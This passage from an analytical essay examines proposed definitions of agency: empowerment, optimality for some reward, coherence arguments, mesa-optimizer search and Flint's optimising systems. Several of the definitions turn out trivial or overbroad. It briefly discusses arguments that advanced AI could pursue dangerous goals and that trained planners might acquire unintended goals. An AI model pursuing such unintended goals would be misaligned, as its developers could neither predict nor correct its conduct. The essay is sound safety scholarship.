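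If there are n states and each value lies between 0 and some fixed maximum, every objective is a point in an n-dimensional cube. The weighted sums of three fixed lists span at most three dimensions, so when n is greater than three they take up none of the cube's volume, just as a sheet with no thickness takes up none of a room's. An objective drawn at random from the cube therefore has probability 0 of being one of these sums.

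To get a positive number, Kapelko counts an objective as agentic if it is within ε of the ideal in every state. That leaves a window of width 2ε out of a range of M in each of n states, so the fraction is

(2ε/M)ⁿ

*Joar questions* gives an example with 10 states and a window that covers 0.01 of the range. The fraction is then 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰.

The ideal doesn't appear in this formula, so a small fraction doesn't show that the ideal is special. We get 10⁻²⁰ again if we replace the ideal with a constant objective in the middle of the range, or with the number of paperclips in the building, provided the values stay at least ε away from 0 and M. A target at the edge of the range loses half its window in each state, so the fraction for the objective that gives 0 in all 10 states is about a thousand times smaller than the fraction for Kapelko's ideal.

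The count also treats 2A as a different objective from A, although the two produce the same preferences, and it goes back to a single set of weights. If we allowed every weighted sum of the three lists, with the same tolerance, the exponent would fall from 10 to about 7 and the fraction would rise to about 10⁻¹⁴. The same would again be true of any three independent lists. Kapelko describes the result as a lower bound on the chance that agency forms, but training doesn't draw objectives at random from a cube, so the chance under training could be higher or lower.

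### From smooth functions to spontaneous agency

Despite this tiny fraction, Kapelko concludes that agency is very likely to emerge spontaneously when developers train large models. Kapelko argues that A is smooth and convex, that neural networks can approximate smooth functions efficiently, and that training therefore converges on agentic functions faster than on others.

The smoothness of empowerment is doubtful because empowerment is a maximum, and a maximum of smooth functions can have a corner, as the larger of x and −x does at 0. Kapelko cites a theorem about "maximal functions", but these come from averaging a function over neighbourhoods and are not maxima over actions.

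Kapelko says that the paper has shown A to be convex (bowl-shaped), but it contains no argument for this. Convexity helps because a minimisation procedure can't get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest. The curiosity formula is convex in the model's probabilities, and empowerment is convex in the probabilities that link actions to results. Their sum with positive weights is also convex, but to make a system that minimises it seek surprise and control, we have to reverse the signs, which makes the sum concave. Training also adjusts a network's parameters rather than these probabilities, and a function that is convex in the probabilities generally isn't convex in the parameters.

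The approximation step uses a theorem about how large a network must be to approximate a function with error ε. A network with 20 layers needs at least a constant times ε^(−1/36) parameters. Kapelko takes a network with 10¹⁰ parameters, treats the minimum as an equality and gets ε = 10⁻³⁶⁰. But the theorem gives only a minimum size, so it doesn't show that a network of that size reaches that error. Standard 64-bit arithmetic also can't represent a positive number as small as 10⁻³⁶⁰.

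In the theorem, ε is how accurately a network can copy a function. Kapelko then puts this ε into the formula for the fraction of agentic objectives, where ε is instead how closely an objective must resemble the ideal to count as agentic. Kapelko concludes that agentic functions become rarer as models become more capable, but copying functions more accurately doesn't make the standard for agency stricter.

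The claim of fast convergence relies on results about sparse problems, in which the solution has few non-zero entries. Kapelko applies them because reward functions in reinforcement learning are typically sparse. But a reward that is zero in most states is not the same as a solution with few non-zero entries, and curiosity isn't sparse in either sense.

Even if all these steps worked, they would show only that a network trained to minimise A would learn to do so quickly. A network trained to predict text or win a game has a different objective, and the argument gives no reason for it to start minimising A. The same theorems apply to any smooth function, including a constant one. Agency may well emerge in training, but we would need experiments on trained systems to find out.

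### Measuring control in what a system does

A more promising repair measures how much control a system actually has, instead of examining its formula. Klyubin and colleagues' empowerment measures only how much control a system could have, because it is a maximum over all the ways the system could choose its actions. For example, a mouse at a fork has 1 bit of empowerment even if its program always sends it left. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that empowerment depends on the state, the environment and the available actions, but not on the policy. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) likewise treats the maximising policy as a way to score a state, not a prediction of what anyone will do there.

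If we drop the maximum from the definition of empowerment, we get the information that the system's actions carry about later states under its own policy. Belikov calls this on-policy empowerment, and it cannot exceed ordinary empowerment. We can calculate it for the mouse that sees the cheese on one side and then moves left or right.

| Mouse | Average score | Potential empowerment | Attained empowerment |
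|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | +1 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 bit | 0.72 bits |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Always goes left | 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Once we know where the cheese is, we know what the successful mouse will do, so its move carries no further information. The mouse that tosses a coin gets the highest score. We could raise the successful mouse's score to 1 bit by leaving the position of the cheese out of the calculation, but a mouse that always avoids the cheese would then also score 1 bit.

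Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, ran into this problem when they used empowerment to grade agency. Their simulated maze has cheese on one side, an electric shock on the other, and a cue that reveals which is which. Going left or right traps the agent there. At the start, the agent doesn't know which side has the cheese, so it effectively has two options and 1 bit of empowerment. Once trapped, it has 0 bits. After visiting the cue, it can choose between three distinguishable results, giving log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. These are all potential values. Wilson and colleagues note that by the attained measure, an agent that loves cheese would always score 0, because it always visits the cue and then takes the cheese.

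The attained measure works better when a system has many goals. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, average it over the states a language model meets while acting, and estimate it from the text of the model's actions and observations. Their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with directly calculated values in small grid mazes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. When they made the tasks harder, attained empowerment fell further below its theoretical maximum, and average reward fell with it. The goals in these tests varied from run to run, so a capable model had reason to make different moves from the same position. A model that pursued one goal flawlessly in a predictable maze would score 0. Song and colleagues propose the measure as a test of general capability, which it may well be, rather than as a definition of agency.

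*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a system is an agent if and only if it has some empowerment, the influence of its actions on its observations, and some plasticity, the influence of its observations on its actions. This excludes Franklin and Graesser's payroll program. But the paper also proves that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. The definition therefore isn't trivial, but whenever a system meets it, the system's environment does too. For example, if a mouse in a maze has both properties, the maze also has both and counts as an agent.

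Empowerment also counts pointless control. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) describes a system whose actions set switches unconnected to anything else. Ten switches give it 10 bits of empowerment, although it learns nothing about the world. Measured empowerment also depends on what counts as an action. In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, Tsiokos (2026) simulated a system driven by an outside schedule. Its empowerment was 1 bit when the schedule was treated as the system's own choice and 0 when it was correctly treated as external.

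Measuring behaviour does avoid the algebraic problem that made the original definition trivial, because rewriting an objective doesn't change the score. But the score measures how much difference a system's actions make, not whether the system was trying to make one. To find a drive for empowerment, we might check whether the system moves towards states where its potential empowerment is higher. The agent in Wilson and colleagues' maze does this when it visits the cue, going from 1 bit to 1.58 bits, but it was reducing its uncertainty and looking for cheese, and had not been given empowerment as an objective.

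## Why every policy can be given a goal

We could ask whether some goal explains what a system does, instead of measuring how much control it has. In the simplest version, a system is an agent if its policy is optimal for some reward, meaning that no other policy would earn more. An observer could apply this definition without seeing the system's internals or choosing an ideal objective, but every policy satisfies it if any reward is allowed.

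### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Suppose a mouse lives in two rooms, a kitchen and a cellar, and each hour it either stays or moves to the other room. If it never chooses at random, it has four possible policies: always stay, always move, go to the kitchen and stay there, or go to the cellar and stay there. A reward function assigns a number to each combination of room and action, and a reward counts half as much for each hour it is delayed.

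In the example of the mouse and the cheese, a reward of 0 for everything makes all four policies optimal. So does any other constant reward. A reward of 1 for every move gives a discounted total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, whatever the mouse does. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a classical result of inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer rewards from behaviour, and credits it to Stuart Russell (1998) and to Andrew Ng and Russell (2000).

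Refusing to count constant rewards doesn't help much, because we can also reward a policy for doing exactly what it does. Given a policy π, let

R_π(s, a) = 1 if π chooses action a in state s, and 0 otherwise

For the mouse that always moves, this reward is 1 for moving and 0 for staying, in either room.

| Policy | In the kitchen | In the cellar | Total if it starts in the kitchen | Total if it starts in the cellar |
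|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | stays | stays | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | moves | moves | 2 | 2 |
| Head for the kitchen | stays | moves | 0 | 1 |
| Head for the cellar | moves | stays | 1 | 0 |

The mouse that always moves earns the maximum at every step. Each of the other policies chooses differently in at least one room, so a mouse following it earns less when it starts there. The same reasoning works for any deterministic policy, however many states and actions there are.

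The policy is uniquely optimal only if we compare policies from every starting room. A mouse that always stays and always starts in the kitchen never sees the cellar, so a policy that differed only in the cellar would earn just as much. A policy of tossing a coin every hour can't be uniquely optimal for any reward of this kind. Tossing the coin is optimal only if staying and moving are equally good, and then always staying is optimal too. The coin-tossing mouse still meets the definition because every policy is optimal under a constant reward.

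A tailor-made reward doesn't explain a policy, because writing the reward down requires already knowing what the policy does in every state. We built the reward from the policy under test, just as we built the remainder f − A from the objective under test. In examples from Abel and colleagues, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock has the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, some researchers penalise complicated rewards or don't allow rewards to be defined in terms of the system's own actions.

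### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

So far the mouse has been a perfect maximiser of whatever reward we gave it. People and animals make mistakes, so an observer who wants to know their goals must also judge how well they pursue them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent this second unknown as a planner, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the system's skill, biases and errors. If p is the planner and R the reward, then

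p(R) = π

The observer sees π and has to infer both p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and how the environment works, so observing for longer would add nothing.

For any policy π and any reward, some planner maps that reward to π. One such planner returns π whatever the reward is. Even complete knowledge of a system's behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward.

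Suppose we know that the mouse heads for the kitchen. All of these pairs produce that policy:

| Reward | What the planner does | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|
| +1 for each hour in the kitchen | maximises the long-run total | The mouse likes the kitchen and acts sensibly |
| −1 for each hour in the kitchen | minimises the long-run total | The mouse hates the kitchen and always does the worst thing |
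| +1 for staying in the kitchen or leaving the cellar | maximises the next reward | The mouse likes making exactly these moves |
| −1 for staying in the kitchen or leaving the cellar | minimises the next reward | The mouse dislikes these moves and always makes them |
| 0 for everything | ignores the reward | The mouse wants nothing and follows a fixed rule |

Most people would choose the top row. Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate and show how to construct such pairs for any policy.

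Some ambiguities about rewards, such as their scale, are harmless. Others disappear if we watch a perfectly rational system in enough different environments. The ambiguity between planners and rewards can remain even then, because a planner can specify mistakes for every new environment.

The consequences could be serious for anyone trying to help. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues about a helper who knows nothing of the true reward. Whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward for which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose. Suppose one room is worth 1 to the mouse and the other −1, and someone who doesn't know which is which must carry the mouse to one of them. The wrong choice yields 2 less than the right one. Tossing a coin gives a loss of 1 on average, and no way of choosing guarantees a smaller expected loss.

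The equation p(R) = π has the same form as F(A) = f, where a wrapper F turned the combined drives A into an arbitrary objective f. The planner is less restricted than the wrapper, which had to preserve any ties in A. A planner takes the entire reward and returns a choice for every state, so it can turn a reward of 0 everywhere into any policy. If we call a system curious whenever some planner would produce its behaviour from a reward for curiosity, every system is curious.

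### Why preferring simple explanations is not enough

An observer might hope to choose between these pairs by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. If we have any pair that fits the policy, we can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward, which takes very little extra code. Starting from the policy, a little more code gives us each degenerate pair. For the last row of the table, it only has to say "ignore the reward and follow this policy". So

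K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(any pair that fits) + c

where K is complexity and c is the small cost of the extra code. Reversing both the planner and the reward is cheap too, since it only takes two minus signs. An observer who excluded the degenerate pairs would therefore still have trouble telling a mouse that likes the kitchen from a self-defeating mouse that hates it.

A chess program shows why this happens. We could say it wants to win and chooses the best moves for winning. We could also say it wants nothing and plays the moves a program that wanted to win would choose. The second description reuses the first and adds only a few words.

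The proof assumes a programming language in which these conversions are short. Somebody could design a language with a one-character code for the intended pair, but would have to know the pair beforehand. More importantly, the inequality shows only that a degenerate pair is not much longer than the intended one. A standard way of favouring simplicity halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. For a chess program that plays almost perfectly, the preference for simplicity might well select the right pair.

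Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with informal arguments, that any reasonable account of a person's goals and biases would be much longer than the degenerate ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to specify the size of every such effect and how much of it is error. People in different cultures judge what counts as error differently, and one person may change their mind about whether a choice was rational. If the conjecture is right, a preference for simplicity would lead an observer away from the intended explanation of human behaviour.

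They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these can't come from observation alone. People often agree about what somebody else wants and where that person is being irrational, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

### Whether coherence implies a goal

Tailor-made rewards also feature in a long debate about advanced AI. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap it prefers. After three swaps, it can end up with the fruit it started with and three pennies fewer. According to coherence arguments, a system that avoids losses like this will act as if it had given every outcome a consistent numerical value, or utility, and were maximising the expected total. Some people have argued that advanced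 AI systems will avoid such losses, therefore maximise expected utility, and therefore pursue goals, perhaps dangerous ones.

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to the last step. As Grace (2021) explains in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, even a creature that just twitches on the ground maximises some utility function. Its utility can be 1 if it does whatever it in fact does in each situation, and 0 otherwise, where a situation includes the whole history of the world so far. Twitching isn't goal-directed in any ordinary sense, so maximising expected utility doesn't imply having a goal. Grace also points out that paying to end up where you started doesn't prove incoherence, since someone who pays to fly to Paris and back may have wanted to visit.

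Shah's argument leaves open whether AI systems will have goals. He thought that predicting they will requires a further premise, for example about what kinds of system people will want to build. *There Are No Coherence Theorems* disputes an earlier step. It denies that any theorem shows that a system must act as an expected-utility maximiser to avoid the risk of choosing a strategy that is worse than another available one.

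*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) answers Shah's objection by restricting what the utility can be about. In its setting nothing happens by chance and only the state at some final time has value, so for the mouse only the room it ends up in matters. If always staying is optimal, the kitchen must be worth at least as much as the cellar, because a mouse in the kitchen could have gone to the cellar. By the same reasoning, the cellar must be worth at least as much as the kitchen, so the two rooms have equal value. The same argument, applied to the last move, shows that always moving is optimal only if the rooms are equally good. Always heading for one particular room is optimal if that room is worth more.

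If we require a goal to be about the final room and to value the two rooms differently, two of the four policies pass and two fail. So a definition based on behaviour can exclude some policies once we restrict the goals. Wentworth and Lorell's proof depends on this restriction, and they note that any policy is optimal for some goal if we may also choose rewards for earlier steps. They think coherence is informative about systems that act now to affect a distant outcome.

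The requirement becomes much weaker when there are more rooms. Suppose there are ten, and the mouse can get from any room to any other in one step. Only its last move matters, because it can reach the best room from anywhere. A policy specifies a last move for each room the mouse might be in, which gives 10¹⁰ combinations. If those moves lead to ten different rooms, all the rooms must be equally good, and the policy fails. If some rooms are never the destination, we can give them a value of 0 and the rest a value of 1, and the policy passes. Only 10! = 3,628,800 combinations fail, or about one in 2,756, so a mouse that chose its moves at random would very probably meet the requirement.

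The answer also depends on what counts as a state. If the cellar contains a logbook that records the mouse's whole route, the final state includes the history. For any policy, we can then assign a value of 1 to the records it produces and 0 to all others, so every policy is again optimal for some goal. To exclude Shah's twitching creature, the observer has to decide that the creature couldn't have a record of its own twitches as a goal.

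Grace replies to Shah that even if coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour, it may make some kinds more likely, because a system with conflicting preferences has a reason to change them. In one of Grace's examples, an assistant program offers to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 for extra morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The result is a $6 membership for evenings only, when the $5 one had no such limit. Some strange utility function would make this sequence optimal. But if the program prefers its user to have more money and a better membership, and weighs these preferences inconsistently, it or its makers have a reason to correct the inconsistency. Grace expects such corrections to make systems more goal-directed on average, but acknowledges that the strength of this pressure is unknown and that people are still incoherent.

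This seems a reasonable answer about how AI systems may develop, but it doesn't save a definition based only on behaviour. Grace compares what a system does with its internal preferences, using the example of two parked cars. The couple in one are enjoying each other's company, and the couple in the other can't agree where to go. The cars behave identically for now, and only someone who looked inside would know which was likely to drive off.

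### Relative verdicts and trivial ones

Abel and colleagues treat the problem of choosing acceptable goals as one case of a more general problem. They start from a four-part definition of agency, largely due to Barandiaran and colleagues in 2009. Under it, an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that whoever applies the definition must make an independent choice for each part. They call this set of choices a reference frame, and conclude that agency is always relative to one.

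In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, we can treat a stick as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings. We can also draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or around only the last few layers, and this choice can change which policy is optimal. We might say that a bird is the source of its own flapping, while a wall falls only because a wrecking ball hit it, but the result of Kenton and colleagues' causal test for agents can depend on which variables we choose. To attribute goals, the observer needs a standard that separates meaningful goals from constant and tailor-made ones. The observer also has to decide which changes in behaviour count as adaptation, because we can see a policy that responds differently to different inputs either as adaptive or as a fixed rule that always treats the same input in the same way.

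The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal definition of a frame, and a proof, to later work. They call the choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that different choices can lead to different verdicts. Some choices may still be better than others, and they suggest that we might select frames by how well they help us predict or explain behaviour.

Agency could be relative, meaning that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the observer's choices, without being trivial. A definition of agency is trivial if every system satisfies it once those choices are made. Motion, for example, is relative to a frame of reference. A passenger on a moving train is at rest relative to the train and in motion relative to the ground. But once we choose the ground as the frame, some things are moving and others are not.

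The two-room mouse shows the difference. Suppose we call a policy adaptive if it chooses different actions in different rooms. If the actions are "stay" and "move", the policies that head for the kitchen or the cellar are adaptive, and always staying and always moving are not. But we could also name the actions "go to the kitchen" and "go to the cellar". The mouse that heads for the kitchen then chooses the same action in both rooms, so its policy isn't adaptive. The mouse that always stays chooses "go to the kitchen" in the kitchen and "go to the cellar" in the cellar, so its policy is adaptive. Renaming the actions changes whether each of the four policies counts as adaptive, although every mouse behaves exactly as before. Two of the four policies are still adaptive under either set of names.

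A trivial definition can be less relative than a useful one. Every policy is optimal for some reward under both descriptions of the actions, so whether a policy meets the definition "optimal for some reward" doesn't depend on which description we use. Relativity makes a definition trivial only if we can choose the frame separately for each system. Each of the four mice is adaptive under one description or the other, so all four would count as adaptive if we could choose a description for each mouse. An observer can avoid this by choosing one description before looking at the mice and using it for all of them.

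## Defining agents by an internal search process

The planning mouse and the mouse that looks up its moves in a table behave identically but choose their moves in different ways. According to Hubinger and colleagues, a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score highly on an objective function, and if it explicitly represents that function. The planning mouse does this on a small scale when it scores two moves and picks the better one, but the mouse with the table neither searches nor represents an objective function.

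Hubinger and colleagues were defining optimisers rather than agents. Their definition also covers the algorithms that train neural networks, because these search through possible parameter settings, but few people would call them agents. Still, an internal search is an obvious candidate for the part that makes a system an agent.

### The bottle cap and the liver

Hubinger and colleagues took their bottle cap example from Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, where Filan credits it to Abram Demski. Filan wanted a definition that developers could check against a program's code before running it.

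Some definitions are based on results instead. Under one of them, a system optimises an objective to the extent that the objective reaches much higher values than it would if the system didn't exist or did something random. A bottle without its cap would lose water through evaporation or spills, so by this definition the cap optimises for water staying in the bottle. Filan objects that the cap is just a rigid object.

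A defender could exclude a cap on the grounds that it is easier to describe as a rigid object than as an optimiser. Filan therefore adds the case of the liver, which is hard to describe in any terms. A person whose liver failed would soon stop earning money, so the liver keeps the person's bank balance far higher than it would otherwise be. Yet it seems wrong to say the liver optimises the bank balance.

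Comparing results with and without a system can also miss a real optimiser, as Filan argues in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose somebody will carry the planning mouse to the cheese if its planner fails. The mouse would then get the cheese just as often without the planner, even though the planner searches for the best move. A definition based on search classifies all these cases correctly, because the planner compares options and the cap and the liver don't.

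Whether a system searches also affects how it copes with new situations. A table has entries only for the situations somebody foresaw, while a planner can work out a move in a maze it has never met. Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to argue that training will therefore favour search when situations vary a lot. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidate policies. Training has P bits to spend, and there are N situations that each need a different policy. It costs f(x) bits to produce a network that can do x bits of searching for itself, and training divides the rest evenly between the situations. Each situation then gets

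(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P = 100 and f(x) = x². With 2 situations, the best choice is x = 1, which gives each situation 50.5 bits, barely more than the 50 it would get without search. With 20 situations, the best choice is x = 10, which gives each situation 10 bits, all from the network's own search, compared with 5 without search.

### Idle planners and chess computers

The mouse that goes left whatever its planner outputs also meets the definition, because it still runs the search. Anyone could add a planner to any program and ignore its output, leaving the program's behaviour unchanged. The definition isn't trivial, since it excludes bottle caps and tables. But a system that satisfies it could behave in any way, so we can't infer anything about a system's behaviour from the fact that it contains a search.

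The mouse with the crossed wire also meets the definition. Its moves depend on its plans, and it fails because its planner incorrectly predicts where each signal will take it. Counting this mouse as an agent seems more reasonable, since a person with a false belief is still an agent.

The mouse with the table does not meet this definition. Hubinger and colleagues say that a model which learns the correct output for each input separately, as a table does, can never be a mesa-optimizer. This distinction is useful for predicting what will happen in new situations, but less useful for avoiding harm in familiar ones, because a mouse with a table copied from a dangerous planner would make the same dangerous moves.

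We can also easily turn a table into a search by storing scores instead of moves. When the cheese is on the left, going left scores 1 and going right scores 0. When the cheese is on the right, the scores are reversed. A short loop compares the two scores and picks the move with the higher one. This program searches through its possible outputs for the one that scores best on a function it stores, so it meets the definition of an optimiser as written. We can do the same with any deterministic policy by storing its tailor-made reward as the scores.

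The definition could exclude the table of scores by requiring the search to predict what each option would lead to and to score the result. That would also exclude programs that only search for a number. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) describes a computer finding the square root of 2 by starting from a guess x and adjusting it in small steps that reduce (x² − 2)², which is a search with an explicit objective. Without the extra requirement, a payroll program that calculated a square root this way would count as an optimiser while it did so.

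Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge having no general and precise definition of an optimiser. They assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one. In a later review of the bottle-cap post, Filan knew of no definition that would let people tell from a system's workings whether it was an optimiser.

The definition also covers too much if anything that contains a search process is an agent. A chess computer searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to, so the building that houses it would be an agent, and so would the city around it. A stone would become an agent if we drilled a hole in it and inserted a chip that runs a search. Hubinger and colleagues don't intend the definition to be this broad. For them, a mesa-optimizer is a whole network that runs an optimisation process,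 not a smaller agent inside the network. But the network is part of a server, and the server is part of a data centre, so the definition needs a reason to count the network as an agent but not the server or the data centre.

### Requiring the search to cause the behaviour

The natural fix is to require that the search cause the system's behavior. This excludes the mouse that discards its plans and the building, which stays where it is whatever the computer plays. The search must also be one that the system itself is running now. If past searches counted, a system that follows the table would qualify because the original mouse's search produced the entries, and the bottle cap would qualify because a designer's search produced its shape.

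The philosopher Donald Davidson appealed to causes for a similar purpose in 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates his argument with Larry, who goes to the barber for a haircut. Larry also wants a soda and believes he can get one there, so either wish would make sense of the trip. According to Davidson, Larry went for the haircut because that wish caused him to go and the wish for soda didn't. Similarly, the mouse that discards its plans has a plan for getting the cheese but doesn't act on it.

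Davidson also saw that causation isn't enough. He imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His wish and belief have caused exactly the movement they would justify, but he didn't let go intentionally.

According to the standard theory of action, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the right mental states must therefore cause the action "in the right way". Philosophers have been trying to explain that phrase for half a century. One proposal is that nothing may come between the intention and the movement, which would exclude the climber's attack of nerves. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, objects that ordinary intentional actions usually have gaps between intention and movement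 too.

Another proposal is that events must follow the agent's plan. This fits the case of a gunman who misses his victim but startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. But Keil points out that no plan covers every detail, so hardly anything happens exactly as planned. The pigs also didn't contradict any part of the gunman's plan, because he hadn't thought about pigs.

Some philosophers would leave it to neuroscientists to find out what is physically abnormal about such cases. Keil replies that someone would first have to tell the neuroscientists which cases were deviant, since the distinction between normal and deviant causes doesn't exist in nature. He compares this with medicine, where a drug's side effects differ from its other effects only in being unwanted. A theory of agency is also supposed to explain control, so it can't simply require that the agent control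 the movement throughout, even though that requirement sounds right.

Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* reports that cases like the climber's have no standard solution. Of the proposals it lists, one by Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop seems the easiest to apply to machines. They hold that the movements in these cases are not sensitive to the intention. If the climber had intended something slightly different, his hands would not have moved in a correspondingly different way.

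Suppose the chess computer in the building warms the room while it searches, and the warmth makes a thermostat switch off the boiler. The search has caused the building to do something, so the building meets the simple causal requirement. But the boiler would still have switched off if the computer had chosen a different chess move after an equally long search. The planning mouse is different, because changing its plan changes what it does.

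Keil thinks this proposal goes beyond what a theory like Davidson's can offer, because that theory deals with the events that actually caused an action, not with what would have happened otherwise. An engineer who can alter the plan inside a program needn't share this worry. Experiments on trained networks and causal tests of agency both rely on such interventions.

However, requiring sensitivity doesn't exclude the table of scores, because swapping two of its scores changes the mouse's move accordingly. So even with the causal requirement, any deterministic policy can belong to a system that passes, unless the definition also restricts what the search may be about.

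### When the parts lie in different systems

Suppose we move the mouse's planner to a laptop. A camera on the wall shows the laptop where everything is, a person types in what the mouse should look for, and the laptop sends the chosen moves to the mouse by radio. The mouse behaves as it did before, but it no longer contains a search process.

The forum post *Decomposing Agency* (owencb, 2024) divides agency into goals, situational awareness, planning and the capacity to act. Someone making tea wants the tea, knows where the kettle is, decides to go downstairs and has the hands and legs to do it. One person usually has all four, but people often divide them among themselves. A coach may supply only the planning, while a management consultant supplies planning and knowledge of the situation. A doctor who follows the wishes of a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goal.

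In our example, the person supplies the goal, the camera provides awareness, the laptop plans and the mouse can act. The laptop is an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition once it has a goal, because it then contains both a search and an objective. But its actions are only radio signals. If we want the agent to be what fetches the cheese, we have to count the laptop and the mouse as one system, and perhaps include the camera and the person as well.

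We could also put the objective on a second laptop, which receives descriptions of possible results and sends back scores. Neither laptop then contains both the search and the objective, so neither meets the definition on its own, although together they do exactly what the planner did. A designer can therefore make any system meet the definition without changing its behaviour by adding an idle planner, and can make every component of an agent fail it, again without changing the agent's behaviour, by separating the search from its objective.

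Splitting an agent up might also make AI safer, if developers could build a planner without goals of its own. *Decomposing Agency* argues that this is possible in principle, since people can work out how a burglar would get into their house without wanting to burgle it. But it warns that developers who train a powerful planner may accidentally give it goals.

Developers already build AI agents out of separate parts. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) describes such an agent as a model placed in a loop that perceives, reasons and acts. The model alone turns a prompt into a response and keeps no memory of earlier prompts. The agent built around it accumulates memory and uses tools. Its goal may be given as ordinary text, so a developer who inspected only the model's parameters could miss it.

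Foster distinguishes between executing a policy and generating one, a distinction that resembles the difference between a lookup table and a planner. An automated trading program executes a strategy that analysts wrote beforehand, while the new kind of agent works out a course of action after it receives a goal. Foster concedes that the model behind such an agent is a fixed function while it runs, so a large enough table could in principle give the same responses. The distinction therefore depends on how the system produces its responses.

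### Optimisation without an optimiser

Flint defines optimisation in terms of a whole physical system, which avoids the question of which part does the searching. An optimising system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. The square-root program still arrives at the square root of 2 if someone overwrites its current guess while it is running. A building crew and its site also form an optimising system, because the crew will replace any walls that are removed.

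The definition doesn't require a search. A ball in a valley qualifies, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. A tree together with its soil and air also qualifies, because the tree can regrow after someone cuts it off at the base. Colliding billiard balls don't qualify, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. A capped bottle of water stays as it is, but it doesn't qualify because nothing tends to bring back a water molecule that gets out.

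We can apply this to the four mice if we suppose that each one chooses again whenever somebody puts it back in the centre.

| Version | Runs a search | Plan determines the move | Where the mouse ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | with the cheese |
| Plan discarded | yes | no | on the left |
| Direction reversed | yes | yes | on the side without cheese |
| Choices copied into a table | no | no | with the cheese |

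Each mouse and its grid together form an optimising system, although the targets differ. The mouse that always goes left is like the ball in the valley.

Flint also considers retargetability, which is how easily a tiny physical change could give a system a new target. In a large maze, a programmer could send the planning mouse to a different spot by changing the line of code that specifies its target. With a table, the programmer would have to rewrite the entries for many positions. No tiny change to a ball will make it roll somewhere else. Flint suggests that retargetable systems may contain something like the agents we have in mind, and retargetability partly distinguishes the planner from the table without mentioning search.

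Flint's account doesn't define where an agent ends. A person trying to make money and the surrounding economy together form an optimising system. Flint says there is no answer to whether the person's liver is the part doing the optimising, just as there is no answer to whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. Flint prefers to "dissolve the concept of an optimizer" and ask only about the whole system. Agents are then a narrower class of optimising systems. The research group Dovetail similarly says that agents, unlike a ball rolling into a valley, are "trying" to bring about the changes they cause. Neither Flint nor Dovetail provides a test for this distinction.

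Developers need a boundary because they must decide what to inspect and what to switch off. Flint offers a partial guide called duality, the extent to which we can separate the optimiser from what it works on. A robot that moves a vase can cope if somebody shifts the vase, but cutting one of its wires may disable it, which suggests that the robot is the optimiser. A tree has no such division. The mouse with its planner in a laptop has too many candidates for the optimiser, since a few scrambled bits in the laptop, a broken radio, a covered camera or a missing wheel would each keep it from the cheese.

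## Experiments that look for search inside trained networks

If scrambling a few bits in the laptop stops the mouse from finding the cheese, those bits mattered. Researchers run similar experiments on trained neural networks to find out whether the networks contain a search process and whether that process determines what they do. Nobody wrote a planner into these networks, so researchers have to look for one in the activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output.

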